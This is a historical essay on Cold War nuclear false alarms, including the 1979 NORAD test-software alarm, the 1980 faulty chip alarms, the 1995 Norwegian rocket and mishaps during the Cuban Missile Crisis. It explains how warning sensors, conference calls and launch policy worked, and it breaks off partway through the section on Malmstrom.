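# Cold War near misses in which false alarms met political crisis, and what they show about AI risk

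## Missile warning, alert levels and the meaning of a near miss

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready for use at short notice. Each also built an early-warning network of satellites, radars and computers to detect an enemy missile soon after launch. Several times these networks produced false alarms, which are reports of attacks that were not happening. The cause was a failed part, a human error, or a sensor picking up something harmless. Most false alarms came on quiet days, and officers dismissed them within minutes. A few came while the two governments already feared war, when the false alarm and the political tension could each make the other more dangerous.

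Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in these episodes. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed two American alarms in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) because they are among the few real cases in which people had to decide whether to trust a computer's warning of a nuclear attack.

### How early warning worked

The American system checked for a missile twice. Infrared satellites detected the heat of the burning motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, sets out the order in which reports of a Soviet attack should arrive. The satellites would report first. Coastal radars called Pave Paws would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the large northern radars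 of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect land-based missiles several minutes later. A radar in North Dakota would report last, when the warheads were near the end of their flight.

A Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes from the satellites and about 15 from the northern radars. Submarines could fire from much closer, and the radars that watched for them in the 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, about a submarine missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm. In a memo described in the National Security Archive's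 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wrote that the experience made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

Two-sensor confirmation, which engineers called "dual phenomenology", is the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must detect a launch before anyone treats it as real. It works because the things that cause false alarms in satellites, such as sunlight glinting off clouds, don't usually cause them in radars. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites raise one false alarm a year, as a White House analyst expected in 1969, and that the radars do the same. If each alarm lasts ten minutes and the two systems' false alarms are independent, they would overlap about once in 26,000 years.

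Comparing satellite and radar warnings protects against false alarms only to the extent that the two are independent. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms "infinitesimal", but the National Security Archive (2019), which published their study, noted that later analysts were less certain. Satellites and radars may share no weakness, but their data pass through the same computers before reaching decision-makers. In June 1980 a failed chip inserted false missile counts into messages after the data had left the sensors. Officers could tell that something was wrong because some of them had a separate line to the sensors, which showed no missiles.

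The order in which radars were expected to detect an attack also helped people judge whether an alarm was real. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told his superior about a seven-minute alarm that began with a computer mistake at the North Dakota radar. He thought an attack very unlikely from the start, because that radar should have been among the last to report one and the others had reported nothing.

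### Conference calls and alert levels

Every American sensor reported to NORAD, a joint US–Canadian command headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Three other command posts received the satellite and Pave Paws radar data directly, and NORAD's processed summary of everything else. These were the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, its standby in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles. When something ambiguous appeared, the four posts held one of three grades of conference call.

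A Missile Display Conference brought together the duty officers. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, and another 78 that officers called because a detection might have indicated a threat to North America. At the end of the call, the NORAD commander judged whether a threat existed.

If he thought one possible, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in more senior people, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. The procedures for this call included getting airborne command posts (aircraft from which leaders could direct a war) ready to fly. The senators found four such conferences in 1979 and 1980.

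The top grade was the Missile Attack Conference, which, according to the senators, brought in all senior personnel including the President. Nobody had ever convened one for a real warning. President Carter took part in a simulated one on 6 October 1977, and the National Security Archive (2024) quotes an aide who remembered more than 20 people on the line, most of them strangers to Carter. According to the Archive, the most senior person on the call would decide whether the situation required the President, so his participation was less automatic than the senators implied.

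Podvig's reconstruction shows that SAC's duty controller could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines without waiting for any conference. Bombers on the ground were easy targets, so a 1980 Department of Defense memorandum held that their readiness had to rise on any missile warning, "however unlikely" it later proved.

All of this happened within minutes, in response to one report. The DEFCON scale (short for "defense readiness condition") measures the forces' general readiness for war, which changes more slowly. It runs from DEFCON 5, normal peacetime readiness, down to DEFCON 1, which means war is under way or about to start. At DEFCON 4 the forces tighten security and watch the opponent more closely, at DEFCON 3 they stand ready to move faster than usual, and DEFCON 2 is one step below maximum readiness. Different commands can be at different levels. In October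 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, SAC went to DEFCON 2 while most other US forces stayed at DEFCON 3. Leaders usually change the level because of political events and hold it for days or weeks. Burr and Kimball (2022) note in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that raising nuclear alert levels has been rare since 1962.

The level of a warning conference and the DEFCON level can therefore differ widely. A Threat Assessment Conference may begin and end at DEFCON 5, and forces may spend a month at DEFCON 3 without a false alarm. The worrying case is a false alarm that reaches forces already on high alert.

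### Three launch policies

How much harm a false alarm can do depends above all on what a government plans to do with a warning.

"Riding out" an attack means retaliating only after enemy warheads have exploded. Launch on warning means firing in response to sensor reports, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing while an attack is arriving, but people used the term loosely. The US Joint Chiefs defined it the same way as launch on warning, according to the National Security Archive, whereas SAC used it to mean a launch that waited for confirmation of the attack. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Soviet plans in which the launch order had to wait until instruments detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

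A false alarm can put missiles on a screen, but it can't make a crater. If a government really waits for explosions, then false data alone will not start a war, however convincing the data look. Under launch on warning, false data that get past the people reading them are enough. And nobody can take the decision back. Bombers can turn round, but as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) points out, a ballistic missile has no recall and no self-destruct mechanism. (The group campaigns to take missiles off high alert, though on this point nobody disputes it.)

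Launch on warning also leaves the President little time to decide. A 1975 RAND Corporation study found that Minuteman missiles, the main US land-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential order. Detecting an attack, assessing it and reaching the President would take up most of the rest of the half hour. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the President would have three to seven minutes to decide.

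The purpose of launch on warning was deterrence. If Soviet planners believed that American missiles would be gone before their own arrived, they would gain nothing from a surprise attack on the silos. Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the option would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive". Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of nuclear policy who took the threat to the silos very seriously, still called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis. Odom attacked the newly adopted launch-under-attack option in 1979, arguing that the warning systems were "just not good enough". Under President Reagan, the official position was that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would keep Moscow uncertain about whether it would use it. Meanwhile, SAC trained its crews to launch on warning. The capability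 therefore existed, and whether a false alarm could have triggered it depended on one person's judgement within a few minutes.

Soviet practice is harder to establish. According to Podvig, Soviet forces in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership issued a "preliminary command". Even then, the General Staff would wait for positive confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of explosions. This caution is partly explained by geography. The Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward, so its satellites could confirm a radar report but could not give leaders more time. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of high alert, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet posture as the sensors improved. Podvig's account is more detailed than Blair's, but he admits that almost no documents on Soviet accidents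 are available and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. His account also describes procedures, and nobody knows how closely frightened leaders would have followed them. Much of the argument about the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 depends on that question.

A government can require confirmation from two kinds of sensor and still launch on warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) described Russian practice after the Cold War as waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning, then possibly launching before any missile had landed.

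### Where false alarms came from

Some false alarms began with a real object that a person or program misread. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The launch was unusual only because the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported the next morning in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The sensors had worked, and a second kind of sensor might even have confirmed the detection, because the missiles were real.

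In other alarms, a computer or a communications link generated false data when there was no object to detect. The officers on duty could quickly find the error by comparing the display with the raw sensor reports, if they had access to those reports and thought to check them.

Human and procedural error is the remaining source of false alarms, and it can produce the most convincing ones. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack that came from a simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who put a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive calls that story a distortion. It says that test software was running and its output crossed into the live display, and that NORAD could never reproduce how this happened. In both accounts, the false attack was convincing because exercise designers had made it realistic. The disagreement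 also shows that human error and equipment failure can overlap, since someone chose to run a simulation on equipment that could pass its output to the live system, and the equipment then did so.

### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is an event that did no harm but could have led to disaster if a few things had gone differently. Calling an event a near miss requires a judgement about what could have happened, so people can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it was one.

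A malfunction alone is not a near miss. On 28 May 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the standby post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference. War would have required many people to blunder one after another. The seriousness of an incident depends on how many safeguards still worked, and the Union of Concerned Scientists concedes that in most known incidents only one or two had failed.

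In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States went to DEFCON 3 after the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to the region. The alert was risky, perhaps riskier than any false alarm caused by a faulty chip. Unlike a false alarm, though, it was a deliberate response to a real message, and officials could reverse it.

People disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms of June 1980 were. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, since the people in the system had judged the data correctly. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought such confidence was misplaced. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers "or worse" if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious tension with Moscow. Both views can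 be right, because the senators were describing what happened on 3 and 6 June, while Sagan was considering how small a change in circumstances could have led to a worse outcome.

Sagan's point suggests sorting events by whether they involved a technical or procedural fault and whether they occurred during an acute crisis. An acute crisis here means days or weeks in which leaders thought war with a named opponent might be close.

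| | No acute crisis | Acute crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | US false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 | Mishaps during the Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 |
| **No fault** | Routine test launches that everyone read correctly | US alert of October 1973 |

The table sorts individual events, since a single crisis can contain both deliberate moves and accidents. Two famous cases from 1983 are hard to place in it. The Soviet false alarm in September was plainly a fault and the NATO exercise Able Archer in November was not, but historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought war was near that autumn.

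The cases with both a fault and a crisis matter most here because a crisis makes a fault more dangerous. Podvig makes this point about false alarms and breaches of command procedure, which he ranks as the most dangerous kind of nuclear incident. People who already expect an attack need less evidence to believe that one has begun. Forces on high alert are also closer to firing, so fewer steps remain at which somebody might notice the mistake.

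A fault can also make a crisis worse, or start one. The precautions set off by a false alarm are real, and an opponent who detects bombers starting their engines can't tell that the cause is a faulty chip. Five days after the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American alert at the time or Soviet officials read about it in the newspapers. After the alarms of the following June, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own screens and respond in kind, in a "chain reaction". An unnamed official said "I hope they have as secure a system as we do" and would not rule it out.

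## False alarms outside an acute crisis

The best-documented American false alarms came when nobody in Washington expected imminent war. They are useful for comparison because they show which checks caught an error under easy conditions. Some of those checks would have worked just as well in an acute crisis, while others depended on the calm.

### The moon and the relay station

In October 1960 an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, people quickly recognised the report as false. The radar was built to detect objects a few thousand kilometres away, whose echoes return in a small fraction of a second. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back, and evidently nobody had programmed the computers to discard echoes that arrived so late.

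The officers had no second kind of sensor to check, because warning satellites were still a decade away. In a popular version of the story, they asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Khrushchev did attend the United Nations there that autumn, so the story is plausible, but it is safer to treat it as an anecdote. If they did ask, the question was sensible, because the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the United States while its leader was there. In an acute crisis Khrushchev would probably have been at home, so the answer would not have reassured them.

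The alarm of 24 November 1961 is also known mostly through retellings, so some details may be inaccurate. In the usual account, SAC headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars at the same moment. Planners had assumed the lines were independent, so a simultaneous failure looked like the start of an attack, and SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines. The crew of a bomber already flying near the Greenland radar then confirmed that the base was intact. All the supposedly separate lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

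No sensor had reported anything that night, so the officers had to decide what the silence meant. They found out by asking someone close enough to know, which would also work in a crisis if an aircraft was in the right place. It wasn't an especially calm time, either, since American and Soviet tanks had faced each other in Berlin four weeks earlier.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon reported to Odom a submarine-launched missile that was actually an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported a launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He wrote that the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to open a call that included Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Brown and the country's top general.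 The officers considered doing so but held a lower-level conference instead. They may have found it easier to bend the rules because a single missile aimed at open water was an unlikely way to begin a war. Officers who were expecting war might well have followed the rules.

Five weeks later, the false data looked much more like a war plan. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and its standby post in Maryland showed a massive Soviet strike on American forces and their command system. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. All of them came from the test simulation that had crossed into the live display.

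In a memo to Carter that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown explained how the officers found the error. Staff at NORAD couldn't immediately tell that the attack was false, and the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference at once. But officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check the direct sensor data, and in less than a minute they found evidence that ruled out a real attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected none. The conference judged the attack false in under six minutes.

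By then at least ten fighters had taken off. The President's airborne command post had also taken off, though neither he nor the defense secretary was aboard.

Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear unit had raised its alert. Forden writes that launch crews for the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) that the bombers and missiles were put on "full alert". Brown and Forden could both be right, since a crew can receive a warning without being ordered to a higher state of readiness. Kimball's account contradicts Brown's. Although Brown had reasons to reassure the President, he had access to the records.

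Official reassurance contained at least one error. In the *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO, officials told the allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. Sagan later found there had been no earlier alert.

Removing the cause of the false alarm was easier than explaining it. When Senator Hart visited NORAD that December, officers told him they had already asked for a separate computer for running tests, but their superiors had refused for "lack of funds". The funding came after the alarm. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the cost of a separate test site at $16 million and concluded that this type of false alarm should not happen again.

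In a crisis, comparing the display with the sensors would still have shown that the alarm was false, since the satellites and radars would have detected nothing. But the officers might have behaved differently during the six minutes. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, David Wright argues that tension between the superpowers was low enough for people to be sceptical from the beginning. In a crisis, Moscow would also have had more reason to worry about ten fighters and a command aircraft taking off.

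### Brzezinski's phone call

The most famous story about the November 1979 false alarm is probably about a different one. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, told it in his memoirs. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, believing everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

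In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this scene to 9 November 1979, but a night-time call doesn't fit well with an alarm that began around nine in the morning. After the Archive published more documents in March 2020, Kimball revised his article and moved the call to 3 June 1980, when an alarm came in the middle of the night. However, he still gave the cause as test software, which was the cause of the November alarm. In one of the documents published in 2020, Odom wrote of the June conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". The missile numbers also fit June better, because SAC's screen showed 200 missiles that night and then 2,020.

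The most likely explanation is that somebody's memory merged the two alarms. The call may still have happened, but this explanation casts doubt on its most dramatic part, in which the national security adviser is a minute away from waking the President to discuss retaliation. On the night in June, NORAD had reported within about three minutes of the first false display that no sensor showed an attack.

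### The failed chip of 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In late May 1980 a 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. Hart and Goldwater found that the chip changed numbers at random, and that which command post received them was also random.

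NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. This helped because the people with the most complete information always saw correct data, but it also meant that nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts saw.

NORAD opened a technical investigation into the brief false displays of 28 May, but the faulty equipment stayed in use. Six days later it caused an alarm that lasted 33 minutes. The timetable below, in Washington time, follows Podvig's reconstruction in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, which draws on documents that don't entirely agree.

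| 3 June 1980 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon's display shows "non-threat" missiles and clears within seconds |
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews stop their engines and stay aboard |
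| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a Missile Display Conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
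| 02:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its own alert a minute later |

Officers had good reasons to disbelieve the numbers. No sensor had detected a launch, the counts didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Shortly after 02:39 the display showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. Officers could discount this without any technical knowledge because they were alive and still in contact with one another.

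It is therefore strange that the duty officer raised the conference to a higher level nine minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. Hart and Goldwater explained this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous". He sees no reason why the officers couldn't have closed the matter before the first conference, let alone the second, and suspects they were following a checklist that didn't cover what to do when they distrusted a machine.

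Whatever the reason for the higher conference, Pacific Command launched its command aircraft because the procedures for that level called for it, and the plane stayed up for several hours. The President's command aircraft near Washington had also taxied into position for takeoff, but a senior watch officer told its crew to wait, according to a fact sheet that Carter read two days later and the National Security Archive has since published. In an acute crisis, the Pacific Command launch would have been more worrying than the aircraft waiting on the ground.

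### The repeat on 6 June

NORAD responded by restoring its computers to their 3 June configuration and trying to reproduce the error. It also installed a program to catch the bad messages. The error returned on the afternoon of 6 June, but the program failed to identify it immediately. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the Maryland post's showed 2,020.

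Two minutes after the first false display, SAC sounded its klaxon again and the crews started their engines. The Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference at the same time. NORAD gave its formal "no" about a minute and a half later, and the conference closed at the four-minute mark. The false numbers kept coming for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the start.

GAO listed a Threat Assessment Conference for that day as well, which Podvig thinks is a mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo dated the same day, supports him by describing the alarm as "contained below" that level. After the first alarm three days earlier, the command posts had set up a permanent voice line among themselves so that a person could override whatever the computers displayed, and the conference this time took two minutes instead of eighteen.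 SAC's response was less reassuring, because its crews still ran to their aircraft even though everybody knew by then that the equipment was producing false attacks.

Hart and Goldwater thought SAC had acted prudently, because starting an engine commits nobody to war. SAC nevertheless changed its instructions, which had required the duty officer to alert the crews on any sign of a missile attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. The senators didn't list the exceptions, but a period of high tension would be an obvious one.

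NORAD also changed the message format so that a line check no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers set to zero. It added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts, and software to check that outgoing messages matched their source data. These were sound repairs whether or not the chip explained everything. Podvig points out that random 2s can't account for a display of 6 missiles or 9,000. When Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

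### Human safeguards

Brown was more worried in private than in public. His memo to Carter of 7 June, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), called the situation "very serious" and said that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He was confident that people would prevent any irreversible step, but he wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms didn't lead somebody to ignore a real one. He wrote that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" and make its repairs with as little publicity as possible.

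Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested what the President might tell anyone who asked. The President could say that the warning system would sometimes produce misleading indications, but that the Pentagon had built "human safeguards" into it. He could add that these would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action.

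The record supports part of this claim. In all the alarms of 1979 and 1980, people identified the error within minutes, and no bomber took off. It doesn't support the promise to catch every false alert, because a handful of successes on quiet days is weak evidence about rare failures during a crisis. GAO, by contrast, wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". That seems too strong for the facts it listed, which concern failures inside American computers and command posts. The Soviet Union responded to the June alarms only with diplomatic questions.

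The people in the system had plenty of practice, but much of it was with sensor reports rather than false data from a computer or communications link. There were 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, and Hart and Goldwater counted another 2,159 in the first half of 1980, or about twelve a day. Every one of them followed either a real physical signal, such as an infrared source that resembled a missile, or a change in the sensors. NORAD officials thought computers or communications links produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of it until June 1980.

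The senators also raised a problem that more practice might not solve. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data of 3 June were wrong, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The question was hypothetical in June 1980, but in an acute crisis officers would have to consider that an enemy might have planted the error. Finding a fault in the computer would then no longer prove that the country was safe.

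### Brezhnev's complaint

The November alarm also caused diplomatic trouble. Brezhnev (1979), in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, asked what kind of mechanism "allows a possibility of such incidents". He was particularly troubled by press reports that neither the President nor the defense secretary had heard of the alarm at the time. His concern was reasonable, although one reason nobody had told the two men was that officers quickly dismissed the alarm.

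American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. NATO was about to decide whether to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom expected Moscow to use the alarm to stir up opposition. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason to send another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside that argument. In a memo of 16 November published by the National Security Archive, Shulman asked whether Americans wouldn't also be concerned if they learned that a similar alarm in the Soviet Union had sent a dozen planes into the air. He added that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

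The hard-liners won, partly because Secretary of State Cyrus Vance approved the harsher draft by mistake, according to the National Security Archive. He reportedly disliked it but was unwilling to reopen the matter. On 4 December a mid-level official read the reply to a Soviet diplomat. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviet embassy answered that Moscow had acted out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

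A software fault lasting minutes thus led to a five-week quarrel. The quarrel did little lasting damage, particularly compared with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan at the end of that December. Odom's suspicion may have been partly right, since a leader can be frightened by something and also see a use for it. But the exchange shows how readily each government attributed the other's behaviour to bad faith, at a time when neither thought war was near.

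The two governments already had ways to talk about such events. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each also had to notify the other immediately if a warning system detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of war, and to announce in advance any plan to test a missile that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other. In 1976 they signed a further protocol on urgent nuclear messages, which apparently stayed secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive.

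These arrangements were poorly suited to the alarms of 1979 and 1980. A test program appearing on a display is neither an unidentified object nor a nuclear accident, and the officers found the error faster than anyone could have written, sent and translated a careful message. The hotline would have been more useful just afterwards, to explain why American aircraft had taken off. Brezhnev complained through his ambassador days later.

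### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Advance notice failed in a simpler way after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch, but the message never reached the radar crews. Forden writes that the rocket looked to them like an American Trident missile, launched from a submarine to explode high above Russia and blind the radars. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had activated his "nuclear football" for the first time.

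Forden's own evidence suggests a less dangerous situation than his description of Russia as "poised, for a few moments at least" to launch a full-scale nuclear attack. The device let Yeltsin talk to his military advisers and follow the situation, so switching it on started a consultation and did not launch anything. Russian satellites were also watching the American missile fields without interruption that year, and Forden is fairly confident that they showed Yeltsin no attack. The main evidence that war was close is what Yeltsin said afterwards, when he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to want to look in command.

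The rocket climbed to nearly 930 miles and flew away from Russia. The radars had to track it for several minutes to establish its direction, which is most of the time available if a missile has come from a nearby submarine. The satellites could rule out a mass launch from the American plains, but they weren't watching the Norwegian Sea. In those first minutes, the rocket looked much like a single missile sent to blind the radars, with the main attack held back until it had worked. Early in 1995 the Russians had little reason to expect such an attack. In an acute crisis they would have had to make the same decision with the same blank satellite display, while already believing that the Americans might be about to strike.

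## Technical and procedural mishaps during the Cuban Missile Crisis

A U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile bases in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island and warned that the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response". American forces began moving to DEFCON 3 that day. Strategic Air Command (SAC) moved to DEFCON 2 on 24 October, when the blockade took effect. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, but SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012), a count of the nuclear weapons each side had ready.

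Much of the American evidence about mishaps comes from one researcher, Sagan, who worked through formerly classified military archives for *The Limits of Safety* and found incidents that the official accounts had left out. NORAD's official history of that half-year devoted only six of its 88 pages to the crisis, according to the American Historical Association. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, has published a list of incidents that follows Sagan wherever the sources disagree.

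### The intruder at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defense centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. American planners thought saboteurs might strike just before a Soviet attack. The guard shot at the figure and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the klaxon ordering nuclear-armed F-106 interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills during DEFCON 3, so they concluded that war had begun.

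The intruder was probably a bear. An officer at Volk Field called Duluth and learned that the alarm was a mistake as the aircraft were starting down the runway. In Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan describes the commander shouting "Don't launch!" as he sped onto the runway with his lights flashing.

In *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, the Air Force historians McMullen, Volan and colleagues instead place the klaxon alarm at Duluth. They write that the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal, sent its aircraft out as a precaution, and recalled them before they left the ground. The base later changed its klaxon system. The historians don't mention faulty wiring or a car, or connect the alarm with Volk Field. But they record that the squadron had kept some of its aircraft at Volk since 23 October, so the two accounts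 may describe the same aircraft, or similar confusion at both bases. In both accounts, crews mistook a sabotage alarm for an order to take off and somebody stopped them in time, but the wiring and the car are less certain.

Volk Field was poorly equipped for clearing up a misunderstanding. The Air National Guard base normally ran at full capacity only in summer, and the plan for sending fighters there assumed they would stay a few hours. McMullen and colleagues describe single, non-military communication lines, few navigation aids, and a hangar door 18 inches too low for the tail of an F-106. The Air Force had to rush to find enough control tower operators for such bases, which may be why somebody had to use a car to stop the fighters.

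The interceptors could plausibly have shot at American bombers, though they couldn't have attacked the Soviet Union. SAC had scattered its B-47s to airports across the region on 23 October with little or no warning to the air defense forces. Eight landed at Duluth, and a Wisconsin newspaper ran a headline about "Mystery Bombers at Milwaukee". The regional air defense headquarters lacked some of the route information it needed to let SAC's bombers through safely. If the interceptors had taken off, their pilots would have been looking for Soviet bombers in the dark, over a region where American bombers were flying unannounced.

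### The Atlas launch from Vandenberg

When the alert began, an Atlas, one of SAC's intercontinental missiles, was waiting for a scheduled test flight at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Crews put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it but left the test equipment on this one. At four in the morning on 26 October, they launched it over the Pacific. Nothing had malfunctioned, but Sagan's account, which Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes at length, emphasises that political leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and didn't know it was happening.

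Michael Krepon, the arms control specialist who wrote that article, could not explain why the test went ahead. He suggested that the base commander might not have "connected the dots", or might have wanted to send Moscow a message. The first explanation needs fewer assumptions, because the test had been approved before the crisis and would go ahead unless somebody thought to stop it. The Pentagon did stop a Thor missile launch planned for 24 October, because the rocket would have flown over Cuba. In November 1960, a Thor had broken up in flight and dropped pieces on the island, reportedly killing a cow. Officials therefore knew that a test launch could be provocative, but they were focused on Cuba and overlooked the test in California.

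The danger of the launch depended on whether any Soviet observer detected it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (which calls the missile a Titan, while Sagan calls it an Atlas) assumes that Soviet intelligence was watching and would have known about the new warheads, but not that this launch was a test. That is possible, but Krepon points out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962. If nobody in Moscow saw the missile, the launch is mainly evidence of how little Kennedy's advisers knew about what their own forces were doing.

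### The Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force was installing its first Minuteman missiles when SAC went to DEFCON 2. Technicians hurried to get them ready without waiting for the usual handover procedures and safety checks. The first was ready on 26 October.

The equipment and codes for enabling a launch were supposed to stay in separate storage until needed. Moving them required armed guards, but none were available, so the crews put everything in the silo together. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, one person could then have physically launched a nuclear missile at a target in the American war plan. For the rest of the crisis, technicians repeatedly took missiles off alert to correct faults and then returned them to alert.

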